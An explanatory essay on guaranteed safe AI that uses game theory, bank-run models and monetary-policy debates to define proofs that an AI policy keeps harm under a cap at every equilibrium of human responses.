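# Proving an AI policy safe at every equilibrium of human responses

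## Why human responses are hard to fit into a safety proof

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within stated limits, or prove a bound on the chance that it will not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named these approaches and described their shared structure. The paper argues that testing alone is not enough, because it can find failures but cannot show that none are left. For example, ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

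A safety proof could in principle cover cases that no tester thought of. But an AI system in use affects people, and they adapt to it. They learn what it rewards, what it fails to detect and when pressure changes its response. One proposal treats these people as players in a game created by the AI's behaviour and requires a proof that holds at every equilibrium, meaning roughly every pattern of behaviour in which no single person has a reason to change what they do.

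### The parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues build a guarantee from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, often by capping the probability of harm. The verifier proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification in the world model. One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structure to disease, its specification caps the risk of harmful use, and its verifier must show that the risk for each sequence stays under the cap.

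The formal definition adds a fourth object, the policy, which takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the AI's next action. The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

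The world model returns a set because engineers face two kinds of uncertainty. They may know the odds of an event, such as a component failing once in ten thousand hours, or they may not know the odds, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. In the second case, they should list the possibilities and check every one.

The most important requirement here is that, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects conservatively. An over-approximation is sound when it includes every behaviour that could really occur, even if it also includes some that never occur. Suppose engineers want to prove that a car stops in time but do not know how wet the road will be. They can let the friction take any value from dry tarmac to sheet ice. If the car stops in time at every value,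 it stops in time on the actual road. If they leave out ice, the proof may succeed and the car may still crash. A missing behaviour can therefore make the proof worthless, which is much worse than including an extra behaviour and failing to prove that a safe car is safe.

### People as sets of behaviours

For many applications the world model has to include people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of people can be both readable and highly accurate. They note that a program that predicted people that well would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. So there may be a trade-off between how well auditors can understand a model and how well it predicts.

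They address this with nondeterminism, in the computer science sense. A nondeterministic model of a person lists a set of possible behaviours (each of which may itself involve chance) without assigning probabilities to which one the person will choose. The verifier must prove that the specification holds for every combination of behaviours that the people in the model could show. Such a model stays readable, since anybody can audit a sentence like "the driver may brake, hold speed or accelerate". The same proof can also include much stricter models of other things, so a developer might describe a car's sensors with great rigour and its encounters with pedestrians only loosely.

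That leaves open which behaviours belong in the set. Engineers can measure a range for road friction and add a margin, because tyres grip the road in the same way whatever software the car runs. But people's behaviour can change in response to the software, as in an example from Dalrymple and colleagues. If an autonomous car covers a million miles without a safety driver having to step in, they write, one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. However, human drivers might start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and the estimate might then no longer hold.

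This warning is about mileage tests, but it applies just as well to proofs. Suppose engineers record how people drive around the first few autonomous cars, treat the range they observed as the set of possible behaviours, and prove the car safe against all of it. The proof is correct, but it covers only drivers who have not yet worked out what the car will do.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. He criticised the practice of estimating a statistical relationship from past data and then using it to predict the effects of a new policy. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In the post-war decades, unemployment tended to be lower in years of higher inflation, so a government might conclude that it could create jobs by letting prices rise. Once it tries, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages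 and prices, and the extra jobs fail to appear. The old relationship was real, but it depended on expectations that people had formed under the old policy. Lucas concluded that a forecaster has to model the things that don't change with policy, such as what people want and what they can do, and derive their behaviour from those.

The Lucas critique is closely related to Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss in connection with specifications. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the Lucas critique people do the optimising, whereas in the case Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, the AI optimises a proxy for harm until the proxy no longer tracks actual harm.

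As a partial remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a deployed system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup controller ready to take over. They also suggest certifying a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. These measures help if a shift in behaviour shows up in the data before it does damage, but they help less if the damage is the first clear sign, as it would be in a bank run.

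### How far proofs can reach into a messy world

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, reaches the same difficulty by a different argument. Worden holds that nobody can make a workable theory of what a large neural network will do, so safety has to come from an outer layer that can veto the network's outputs. That layer needs a world model to predict the consequences of those outputs. Most discussion of world models concerns physics, such as falling objects and moving robots, but many of the unwelcome consequences of AI are social, and a layer that predicts only physical consequences will fail to prevent them.

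Human responses are hard to fit into a safety proof because the available theories of social behaviour are weak. In Worden's account, a good theory in natural science has a known domain of validity, explains a great deal of data from few assumptions and makes predictions. Theories of social life have fuzzy boundaries, are seldom compared systematically with large bodies of data, and often imply that behaviour is unpredictable. This is an argument about whole disciplines, not a measurement, and some areas of social science surely predict better than others. Worden proposes using modest theories that spread their predictions widely, and accepts that the veto will then have to block more of the AI's proposed actions, because fewer actions can be proved safe when the model includes a wider range of human responses.

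Sceptics of formal verification go further and doubt that guarantees about any deployed system are within reach. They argue that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers can prove that a spacecraft's landing software has no internal errors, but the proof doesn't cover the weather, faulty transistors or most of the other things that can end a mission. Biologists have no complete set of rules for deducing what a new virus will do in a human body, and nobody can measure a body or a brain precisely enough to apply such rules. The sceptics add that the gravest threats from AI involve these systems. On this view, developers can hope only for estimates about simplified models over short periods, and should stop calling those estimates guarantees.

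Proponents reply that engineers can design systems to be provably safe and don't need to verify arbitrary ones. They can also require an untrusted AI to supply a proof with every design, which a small trusted program then checks. A proof does not require simulating everything that might happen. For example, the total energy of a weight bouncing on an ideal spring stays constant, so engineers can prove a permanent limit on how far the weight travels without tracing its path. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those beliefs.

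They also argue that a guarantee can include its own uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over *n* steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An ε of one in a thousand gives about 90 per cent over a hundred steps and 37 per cent over a thousand. The calculation is correct, but it needs a bound on ε that keeps holding, and human adaptation undermines that bound. Once drivers learn that a car always gives way, the model stays wrong from then on, rather than erring occasionally at a small fixed rate.

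So the proponents' reply works best for things that engineers design, and the public isn't one of them. The example of the spring still applies to people, though. If some fact about them stayed the same while their behaviour changed, a proof could rely on that fact without simulating anyone's mind. Lucas advised looking for such a fact in what people want.

The largest sums in the field have meanwhile gone to problems that involve fewer people. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, and asks its theory teams for languages in which to model and "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains. The programme began in 2024 to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified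 gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that the agency had cancelled the competition for a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models were improving faster than expected, and many of the abilities the team would have developed now looked likely to arrive without it.

In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tooling, an open-source kit that lets fleets of AI agents write formal models and check proofs about them. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections that power grids, water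 systems and air traffic control now run over the open internet.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a proof about a firewall can cover every message an attacker might send without any theory of the attacker's motives. The thesis includes macroeconomic modelling, the field Lucas was writing about, only as a further frontier, in a group of sciences where Ammann thinks verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Ammann also observes that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. For any system that deals with the public, some of the most important assumptions will be about how people respond.

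### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory can derive behaviour from what people want. Suppose an AI-run navigation system sends two drivers to opposite ends of a one-lane bridge at the same moment. A bend hides them from each other, but both can see on their screens that someone is coming. The drivers are the *players*. Each can go or wait, and each outcome has a *payoff* for each player, a number that is higher the more that player likes the outcome. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 3 and the one who waits gets 2. If both wait, they are delayed and get 1 each. If both go, they meet in the middle, one has to reverse, and they get 0 each.

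| | Southbound driver goes | Southbound driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Northbound driver goes** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Northbound driver waits** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The northbound driver's payoff comes first in each cell. A third option, turning back to take the long way round, is worth −1 whatever the other driver does. Waiting is always worth at least 1, so turning back is a *dominated action*, meaning that another action is better in every case. A driver who cares only about these payoffs will not turn back, and we can predict this without knowing what the driver expects the other to do.

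Going and waiting are harder to predict. A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others are doing. Each driver's best response is to wait if the other goes and to go if the other waits. A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing only their own. "Northbound goes, southbound waits" is one, and so is the reverse. In a third, each driver goes half the time at random. Going then yields 0 or 3 with equal chance, and waiting yields 2 or 1 with equal chance. Both average 1.5, so neither driver can do better by switching. In this equilibrium, the cars meet in the middle one time in four.

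The payoffs do not determine which of the three will occur. Local custom might, and it may differ from one valley to the next. This is normal in games with *multiple equilibria*, so knowing exactly what people want may not be enough to predict what they will do.

The same bridge shows how a safety record can become outdated when people change their behavior. Suppose an autonomous car replaces the northbound driver, and its policy is to wait whenever it detects someone coming. Its sensors miss the other car one time in a hundred, and then it drives on. At first people treat it like any other driver and go half the time, so the two cars meet on one trip in two hundred. Then people learn that the car nearly always waits, so their best response is to go every time. The cars now meet on one trip in a hundred, twice the earlier rate, although the autonomous car hasn't changed. This increase can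 be predicted from the payoffs, but statistics from the early months would not have shown it.

Suppose the specification lets the two human drivers' cars meet on the bridge on at most 30 per cent of trips. A verifier that allows for every human behaviour must allow for two drivers who both always go. The cars then meet every time and the proof fails, as it would for any policy that sends two cars to the bridge together, however sensibly most people drive. This is an extreme case of the drawback that Worden accepts.

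The opposite approach is to predict a single behaviour. If northbound traffic goes first by local custom, the predicted chance of a meeting is zero, and the proof would succeed even under a cap of 10 per cent. But the proof depends on that custom. Without it, drivers may settle into the random equilibrium, where the cars meet on 25 per cent of trips, and the certified system would violate its specification.

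The set of all three equilibria lies between these extremes. It excludes the case where both drivers always go, since either would gain by waiting, and using it does not require assuming that drivers follow a particular custom. In the worst equilibrium, the cars meet 25 per cent of the time, so the proof succeeds under the 30 per cent cap and fails under the 10 per cent cap, as it should. An all-equilibria guarantee is a proof of this kind, showing that harm stays within the specification at every equilibrium in the set.

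The proof assumes that the drivers are at one of the equilibria. If a northbound driver from a valley where northbound traffic goes first meets a southbound driver from a valley where southbound traffic goes first, each follows the rule that works at home, so both enter the bridge and meet in the middle.

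## What it means to be safe at every equilibrium

The reasoning about the bridge becomes a general definition with a little notation. Call the AI's policy *p*. Together with the world model, *p* settles what happens to each person for every combination of things that people might do, and so it settles everybody's payoffs. That makes a game. Let *E(p)* be the equilibrium set of the game, and let *H(p, s)* be the probability of harm when the AI follows *p* and people play the strategies *s*. (If the world model leaves some odds unknown, *H* is the highest probability it allows.) The safety specification supplies a cap, *c*. An all-equilibria guarantee is a proof of this claim:

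*E(p)* has at least one member, and *H(p, s)* ≤ *c* for every *s* in *E(p)*.

Developers who change *p* create a new game and have to work out *E(p)* afresh.

The bridge example gave two alternatives to a proof for every equilibrium: a proof for all behaviour and a proof for only the predicted equilibrium. Developers could also show that harm stays under the cap for at least one equilibrium, but this means only that a safe pattern of behaviour would last once people had settled into it. A proof for all behaviour covers every equilibrium, and a proof for every equilibrium covers the predicted one.

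The definition requires *E(p)* to have a member because a statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true. Without this condition, a policy could count as safe by creating a game with no equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that a game has an equilibrium if it has finitely many players and actions and the players may randomise. Other games may have none. Suppose an AI settles a dispute between two people by asking each to type a whole number and giving all the money to whoever typed the larger one. Whatever they type, the loser could have won with a larger number, so the game has no equilibrium. Any claim that the policy is safe at all the game's equilibria is therefore true, but it doesn't help predict what the two people will do.

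### The savings pool

Now suppose an AI runs a savings pool for two people and sets a fee, *f*, for leaving early. Their payoffs are as follows, with the first saver's listed first.

| | Second saver waits | Second saver leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **First saver waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 − *f* |
| **First saver leaves** | 8 − *f*, 0 | 5 − *f*, 5 − *f* |

If both leave, the pool fails, and this is the harm. Let the cap be 10 per cent.

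With no fee, both savers waiting is an equilibrium, since a saver who left would get 8 instead of 10. Both leaving is also an equilibrium, since a saver who stayed would get 0 instead of 5. In a third equilibrium, each saver leaves with probability *q*. Leaving then pays 5*q* + 8(1 − *q*) on average, and waiting pays 10(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 2/7, and the pool fails with probability 4/49, or about 8 per cent.

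So at a fee of zero, the pool is safe at some equilibrium. It is also safe at the predicted equilibrium if the forecaster expects the savers to wait, or even to randomise. It is not safe at every equilibrium, because both savers leaving is also an equilibrium, and the pool is then certain to fail.

A small fee doesn't help. With a fee of up to 5, both leaving remains an equilibrium, because a saver who expects the other to leave does at least as well by leaving too. The random equilibrium gets worse, because a fee of *f* raises *q* to (2 + *f*)/7. At a fee of 3, each saver leaves with probability 5/7 and the pool fails about half the time. *q* rises because a fee makes leaving less attractive, so savers are indifferent between leaving and waiting only if they think the other is more likely to leave.

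Once the fee is above 5, leaving is a dominated action. If the other saver waits, leaving pays less than 3 and waiting pays 10. If the other saver leaves, leaving pays less than 0 and waiting pays 0. The only equilibrium left is for both to wait, so the probability of harm is 0 and the guarantee holds. A proof for all behaviour would still fail at any fee, because two savers who leave regardless of the fee will always break the pool.

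Savers who can wait never pay the fee, but those who need to leave early do. With a fee of 6, someone who withdraws to cover a hospital bill gets 2 instead of 8. The proof doesn't account for this loss because the specification counts only failures of the pool, so the guarantee would hold equally well with a fee of 60.

Asking what happens at every equilibrium, rather than at some equilibrium, can also reverse the answer to a practical question. Nakajima (2026), in *When Does Information Sharing Improve Decentralized Discovery?*, considers two people who each search one of two places for a prize, which they split if both find it. Each has a clue that is right 60 per cent of the time, and the two clues may come from the same source. Nakajima proves that sharing the clues makes it more likely that somebody finds the prize if the chance of a shared source is between about 54 and 100 per cent.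 For example, if that chance is 80 per cent, the probability of success under Nakajima's formulas is 71.3 per cent without sharing and 71.7 per cent with it.

Both figures come from particular equilibria, in which the two people follow the same rule and have no way to divide the places between them. Without sharing, there is another equilibrium in which one always searches on the left and the other always on the right, whatever their clues, so they find the prize every time. Neither gains by switching sides, even when their clue points to the other side. Switching would give them a 60 per cent chance of being right, but they would have to split the prize, so it is worth 0.3 of the prize on average, against 0.4 for staying. Sharing can't improve on a search that always succeeds, so its benefit holds between two particular equilibria but not across the whole set. Nakajima also proves this limit,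 and advises anyone who makes a claim about deployment to name the mechanism that selects the equilibrium.

### Full implementation

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the requirement that every equilibrium be good, which they call full implementation. They usually try to design rules, such as those of an auction or a vote, for people whose preferences the designer does not know. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999), first circulated in 1977, sets two conditions. Whatever people's preferences are, every acceptable outcome must be possible at some Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium must give an acceptable outcome. Maskin points out that the first condition implies that an equilibrium exists.

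An all-equilibria guarantee is less ambitious than full implementation because it does not require every acceptable outcome to be reachable. Both allow several equilibria if all of them are acceptable, as on the bridge under the 30 per cent cap.

Maskin's theorem concerns which goals any set of rules can achieve. Its central condition, monotonicity, requires an acceptable outcome to remain acceptable when people's preferences change, unless someone comes to prefer an alternative to it that they did not prefer before. Full implementation needs this because an equilibrium under the old preferences is still an equilibrium if nobody has gained a new reason to deviate, so the rules will fail if its outcome has become unacceptable. Maskin showed that monotonicity is also enough when there are at least three people and the goal satisfies a second condition, "no veto power", under which an outcome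 is acceptable whenever everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks it top.

The argument for monotonicity also applies to an AI's policy. Suppose two factories discharge waste that is harmless when the river is high but poisons a village when the river is low. The factory owners don't care about the village, and the AI that sets their fees cannot observe the river, so any behaviour that is an equilibrium at high water is also an equilibrium at low water. The AI can discourage or permit the discharge all year, but no policy will stop it only when it is dangerous.

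Some proofs in full implementation also rely on contests with no equilibrium, like the one with the whole numbers. Under the rules, people enter such a contest whenever they head for an unwanted outcome, so no equilibrium of the whole game can lead to that outcome. Matthew Jackson criticised this device in 1992. *Maskin Meets Abreu and Matsushima* (2021) avoids it when designers can use lotteries and monetary payments. Monotonicity is then necessary and sufficient for full implementation by rules with finitely many actions, even if people randomise.

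### Bank runs and who pays to prevent them

The savings pool is a small version of a famous model of bank runs. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) suppose that people deposit money before they know when they will need it. Some will need it early and the rest can wait. The bank invests in projects that pay well if left to finish but return only the original sum if interrupted. It promises people who withdraw early somewhat more than they put in, which insures them against the risk of needing money early.

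A bank might take £1 from each of 100 depositors, invest it in projects that double the money, and promise £1.20 to anyone who withdraws early. If 25 people need to withdraw, the bank pays them £30. The other £70 grows to £140, and the 75 who waited get about £1.87 each. Those who can wait get more by waiting, so this is an equilibrium. But if everybody withdraws at once, the bank owes £120 and has only £100. It can pay the first 83 people in the queue in full, and the last 16 get nothing. Anyone who expects this does better to join the queue, so a run is also an equilibrium, even though the bank's investments are sound. Diamond and Dybvig describe their model as a real-world case in which it is crucial whether a contract makes the good outcome the only Nash equilibrium or one of several.

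The bank could prevent runs by promising only £1.00, but it would no longer insure anyone, and depositors might as well own the projects directly. It could instead stop paying after, say, 50 withdrawals. At worst it has paid out £60, the remaining £40 grows to £80, and those who waited get £1.60 each. That is more than £1.20, so people who can wait do best by waiting, whatever the others do. This works perfectly if the bank knows how many people will need money early. If 60 people need it, ten of them get nothing when they need it.

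Deposit insurance avoids that. The government guarantees the deposits and pays for the guarantee with a tax that depends on total withdrawals. It can levy this tax even on people who have already withdrawn their money. Waiting is again the best choice for anyone who can wait, and people with a real need still get paid. If the number of early withdrawals is predictable, the government never has to collect the tax, because the guarantee prevents the run that would require it.

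An outside backer could protect the savings pool in the same way, by promising 6 to any saver left behind. Leaving would then be a dominated action even with no fee, because it pays 8 rather than 10 if the other saver stays, and 5 rather than 6 if the other saver leaves. A saver who left to pay a hospital bill would keep the full 8, though the backer would have to pay the other saver 6.

Whether the bad equilibrium is worth excluding may depend on how likely it is. Turdaliev and Zhang (2024), in *Bank Runs and Privately Funded Solutions*, extend the same model and find that when runs are unlikely, privately funded insurance does better than contracts designed to prevent runs. But a proof of safety at every equilibrium fails if a run is an equilibrium and breaks the cap, however unlikely the run is.

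### Threats that people have to believe

The exit fee works because of what would happen in a run, even though no run occurs. Governments and central banks rely on similar reasoning, and economists disagree about when it is sound.

Bassetto (2005), in *Equilibrium and government commitment*, sets up the problem in nearly the same way as an all-equilibria guarantee. A government commits to a strategy that specifies its response to anything households might do. The households then play a game among themselves, and Bassetto asks whether the government can choose a strategy that makes the outcome it wants the only equilibrium. The government must be able to carry out every response. Suppose it taxes investments to pay for police, and people can enjoy their savings only if the police protect them. If nobody invests, the government has no revenue to hire police, and without police nobody has a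 reason to invest. The government can't remove this equilibrium by promising to hire police anyway, because it would have no money to pay them.

The savings pool has the same weakness. To prevent a run, the fee must exceed 5, but a saver who leaves during a run takes out only 5, so the AI must be able to collect the rest from elsewhere, such as the saver's bank account. If it can only withhold money, savers get 0 in a run whether they leave or wait, so neither saver gains by waiting alone and the run is still an equilibrium. The worked example assumes the AI can collect the whole fee.

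Central banks face many equilibria because the prices firms set today depend on the prices they expect. Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe (2009), in *Sophisticated Monetary Policies*, design rules to exclude all but one. The central bank sets interest rates as usual while firms choose the prices it wants. If the average price deviates, the bank can switch to controlling the quantity of money so that each firm's best price differs from the average. That average is then not an equilibrium. Atkeson and colleagues require that the economy still have an equilibrium after any deviation. They point out that a government could otherwise exclude any outcome by promising to respond to it with high spending and no taxes forever.

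Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, argues that such schemes depend on threats that nobody would believe. A government can end a hyperinflation, for example by tying its currency to a commodity. But if people can still trade sensibly at every step, the hyperinflation and its end together form an equilibrium, so the government has not excluded it. To do that, the government must commit to something contradictory, such as tying the currency to a commodity while keeping interest rates at hyperinflation levels. Cochrane calls this a threat to "blow up the economy" and asks why any government would carry it out when it could stop the inflation instead. In Cochrane's reading, the scheme of Atkeson and colleagues contains the same contradiction for a single period, which is enough to exclude the equilibrium.

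Christiano and Takahashi (2018), in *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics*, reply that the conclusion depends on Cochrane's assumption that the economy's output is fixed. In their model, firms produce goods, and the government promises to abandon its usual rule if inflation leaves a certain range. A firm that expects high inflation therefore also expects a recession, which lowers costs, so its best response is to set a low price, and high inflation never starts. A recession is painful, but governments have caused recessions to stop inflation before. So a government can exclude at least some bad equilibria with threats it might really carry out.

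Software answers part of Cochrane's objection. A program charges the fee it was written to charge, so software helps with actions that are possible but that a person would be reluctant to take when the time came. It doesn't help with impossible actions, such as collecting a fee that the AI has no way to collect.

Even then, somebody usually controls the software. Suppose both savers have left and the pool has failed. Charging them 6 each does no good at that point, and an operator who is kind or worried about bad press would waive the fee. If the savers foresee this, they will act as though the fee were zero, and the run is an equilibrium again. The proof of safety would still be correct, but it would cover a policy that the operator was never going to follow.

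Barthélemy and Mengus (2024), in *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games*, work out how strong a government's commitment must be to rule out an unwanted outcome. In their model, the government announces how it will respond to whatever people do, and suffers a fixed penalty if it later breaks its word. The announced response must deter people from the unwanted outcome, and carrying it out must hurt the government less than the penalty would. When people can adjust their behaviour by small amounts, almost any penalty may be enough. For example, a central bank can remove the expectation of a full bailout by committing to one slightly less generous than it would later want to give.

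When people have only a few distinct options, deterrence generally requires a bolder and more costly response. The savers can only leave or wait, and the smallest fee that prevents a run is just above 5. Charging it after a run takes about 10 from the two savers together. If the operator cares only about their payoffs, overriding the software has to cost the operator more than that. Barthélemy and Mengus warn that their result about weak commitments may not hold under imperfect information, fixed costs or repeated dealings, all of which are common where AI systems are used.

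Fixing a policy in software therefore answers the objection to the extent that the software is hard to override and people know it. Safety engineers often want software that is easy to override, as with the backup controller that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. If people expect the backup to treat them more gently, that expectation changes the game, so *p* has to include the backup's behaviour. And if the software is hard enough to override that the fee is credible in a run, an operator also can't waive the fee for the saver with the hospital bill.

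### The argument in five premises

To get from a proof about a game to a conclusion about an AI in use, developers need five premises.

1. *Behaviour.* Once the AI is in use, what people do together is a member of *E(p)*.
2. *Players.* The game includes everyone whose choices can affect the probability of harm.
3. *Payoffs.* The payoffs in the game correctly describe what those people want.
4. *Informativeness.* Harm at the worst member of *E(p)* is low enough to fit under a cap worth having.
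5. *Computability.* The verifier can establish the bound for the whole of *E(p)* with the time and computing power available.

If all five are true, and the rest of the world model is sound, the probability of harm in actual use is at most *c*.

When the premise about behaviour, players or payoffs is false, developers may have a correct proof that doesn't describe real people. A failure of informativeness is less dangerous, because the proof fails and nobody is misled. The same is usually true of a failure of computability, unless the verifier misses an equilibrium and reports success. Experts can miss equilibria too. Economists have studied the New Keynesian model, a standard tool of central banks, for decades, mostly in simplified versions. Khorrami and Mendo (2024), in *Fear, Indeterminacy, and Policy Responses*, analysed the full version and found a new class of equilibria, in which people's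 fear of volatile output during a recession makes output volatile. No conventional interest-rate rule of the kind that Cochrane criticised can eliminate these equilibria.

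## Whether people's behaviour stays within the equilibrium set

The two drivers who bring opposite customs to the bridge each act sensibly given what they expect, but their combined behaviour is outside the equilibrium set. The first premise holds only if people respond well to their expectations and those expectations are right.

Game theorists have long asked why anyone should assume that people will play an equilibrium. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger answered in 1995 that the assumption is justified when players know that the others are rational and know what the others believe. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) points out that this requires far more than rational players, and shows that such knowledge is unnecessary in almost all zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The paper assumes a minimal form of rationality and one further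 condition, and derives that the plausible actions are those that players use with positive probability in equilibrium. It doesn't establish how often players use each action, though, and a cap on harm usually depends on that. The result also doesn't cover the bridge and the savings pool, which are not zero-sum games.

The assumption that behaviour stays within the equilibrium set requires more of people in some games than in others. In the savings pool with an exit fee of 6, leaving is a dominated action, so each saver only has to understand their own payoffs. On the bridge, each driver has to predict correctly what the other will do.

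### Wider sets of behaviour

Developers who doubt that people will play an exact equilibrium can prove the same bound over a larger set of behaviour. This requires weaker assumptions about people, but fewer policies satisfy the bound over the larger set.

One way to enlarge the equilibrium set is to let people make small mistakes. In an *approximate equilibrium*, no player could gain more than a stated amount, the slack, by changing their own strategy. When the slack is zero, this is a Nash equilibrium.

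Another option is to let people coordinate. In a *correlated equilibrium*, each player receives a signal telling them what to do, the signals may be related, and no player expects to gain by ignoring theirs if the others follow theirs. For example, a traffic light at the bridge shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each does best to obey it if the other does.

Signals can also make things worse. Suppose a faulty navigation service picks one of three plans with equal chance: both drivers go, only the northbound driver goes, or only the southbound driver goes. It tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to go knows that the other is equally likely to be going or waiting, so going and waiting both have an average payoff of 1.5. A driver told to wait knows that the other is going, and so waits. Neither driver gains by disobeying, yet the cars meet on one trip in three.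 In the worst Nash equilibrium they met on one trip in four, so the guarantee of staying under the 30 per cent cap holds only if drivers choose independently.

*Quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, describes mistakes more specifically. People choose better actions more often than worse ones and correctly anticipate how often others err. In the usual version, someone with two options picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(*βd*)), where *d* is how much worse it is and *β* measures how sensitive people are to payoffs. They choose at random when *β* is zero and approach exact best responses as *β* grows. In the savings pool at a fee of 6, with a *β* of 0.3, each saver leaves about 10 per cent of the time and the pool fails about 1 per cent of the time. With a *β* of 0.1, those figures are about 37 and 13.5 per cent.

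For a given *β*, this usually gives a single prediction rather than a wide set. But a person who chooses this way between two options gives up at most about 0.28/*β* on average, so their behaviour stays within the approximate equilibria with a slack of 0.5 whenever *β* is above 0.56.

The table gives the worst case in each game for increasingly broad sets of behaviour. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium and an approximate equilibrium. The set of correlated equilibria and the set of approximate equilibria don't contain each other, but the set of approximate correlated equilibria, which allows both signals and slack, contains both.

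| Behaviour that the proof covers | Bridge: worst chance that the cars meet | Savings pool at a fee of 6: worst chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria | 25% | 0 |
| Correlated equilibria | 33% | 0 |
| Approximate equilibria, slack 0.5 | 47% | 0.44% |
| Approximate correlated equilibria, slack 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| All behaviour | 100% | 100% |

On the bridge, most of the damage comes from the slack, but in the savings pool most of it comes from combining slack with a shared signal.

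At a fee of 6, a saver who leaves while the other waits gets 2 instead of 10, a loss of 8. A saver who leaves while the other also leaves gets −1 instead of 0, a loss of only 1. Suppose the savers choose independently and leave with probabilities *q₁* and *q₂*. The first gives up *q₁*(8 − 7*q₂*) on average, which can be at most 0.5. Write *F* for *q₁q₂*, the probability that the pool fails. The limit then becomes 8*q₁* − 7*F* ≤ 0.5, so *q₁* is at most (0.5 + 7*F*)/8, and the same holds for *q₂*. Multiplying the two gives

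*F* ≤ ((0.5 + 7*F*)/8)².

The largest probability that satisfies this is about 0.44 per cent, with each saver leaving about 6.6 per cent of the time. When independent savers leave, they usually do so alone, which is expensive, so they can't leave often.

Now suppose both savers hear the same rumour on half of all days and leave whenever they hear it, so neither ever leaves alone. Each loses 1 on rumour days and nothing on other days, an average of 0.5. This is within the slack, and the pool fails half the time. No pattern within the slack can make the pool fail more often, because each saver loses 1 every time it fails.

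This calculation averages the slack over all days. If people would instead give up no more than 0.5 on any single occasion, a saver who heard the rumour would stay, since leaving means giving up at least 1. The pool would then never fail, so the worst case would be zero rather than 50 per cent. The average seems safer for panics, because somebody who acts sensibly all year and panics on one day gives up very little on average.

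A higher fee restores the guarantee. When both savers leave, each loses *f* − 5 compared with waiting, so the worst-case probability of failure is 0.5/(*f* − 5). Meeting the 10 per cent cap therefore requires a fee of 10, but a saver who withdraws to pay a hospital bill would then receive nothing and owe 2.

### What people do in experiments

Experiments on coordination offer some support for the premise once people have had practice. In a 1990 study, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students repeatedly choose a number from 1 to 7. Each student's pay rose with the lowest number in the group and fell with their own. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all choosing 7 pays nearly twice as much as all choosing 1. In the first round, choices were scattered and matched no equilibrium. Within a few rounds, the lowest number in every group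 had fallen to 1, and most people ended up choosing it. People therefore moved towards the worst equilibrium, which is a good reason to check all of them, although the early rounds lay outside the equilibrium set.

For one-off decisions, exact equilibrium has a weaker record. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, combine slack and signals in a new model. For a given amount of slack, it predicts the approximate correlated equilibrium in which play is most spread out. They tested it on twelve two-player, two-action games for which Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had published human data in 2008. They also collected 201,600 decisions in these games from six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The table shows the average mismatch between predicted and observed play, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

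| Who plays | Quantal response equilibrium | Correlated quantal response equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.0093 | 0.0040 |
| Two AI models | 0.243 | 0.235 |
| A person and an AI model | 0.089 | 0.100 |

For human play, the new model cuts the mismatch by 57 per cent, but it is also more flexible. It can use a different slack for each player and action, which gives it four adjustable numbers, while three numbers fully describe the outcomes of each game. A version with a single slack for everybody has a mismatch of 0.0072, which beats the older model by a smaller margin. All these figures measure how well the models match the data they were fitted to.

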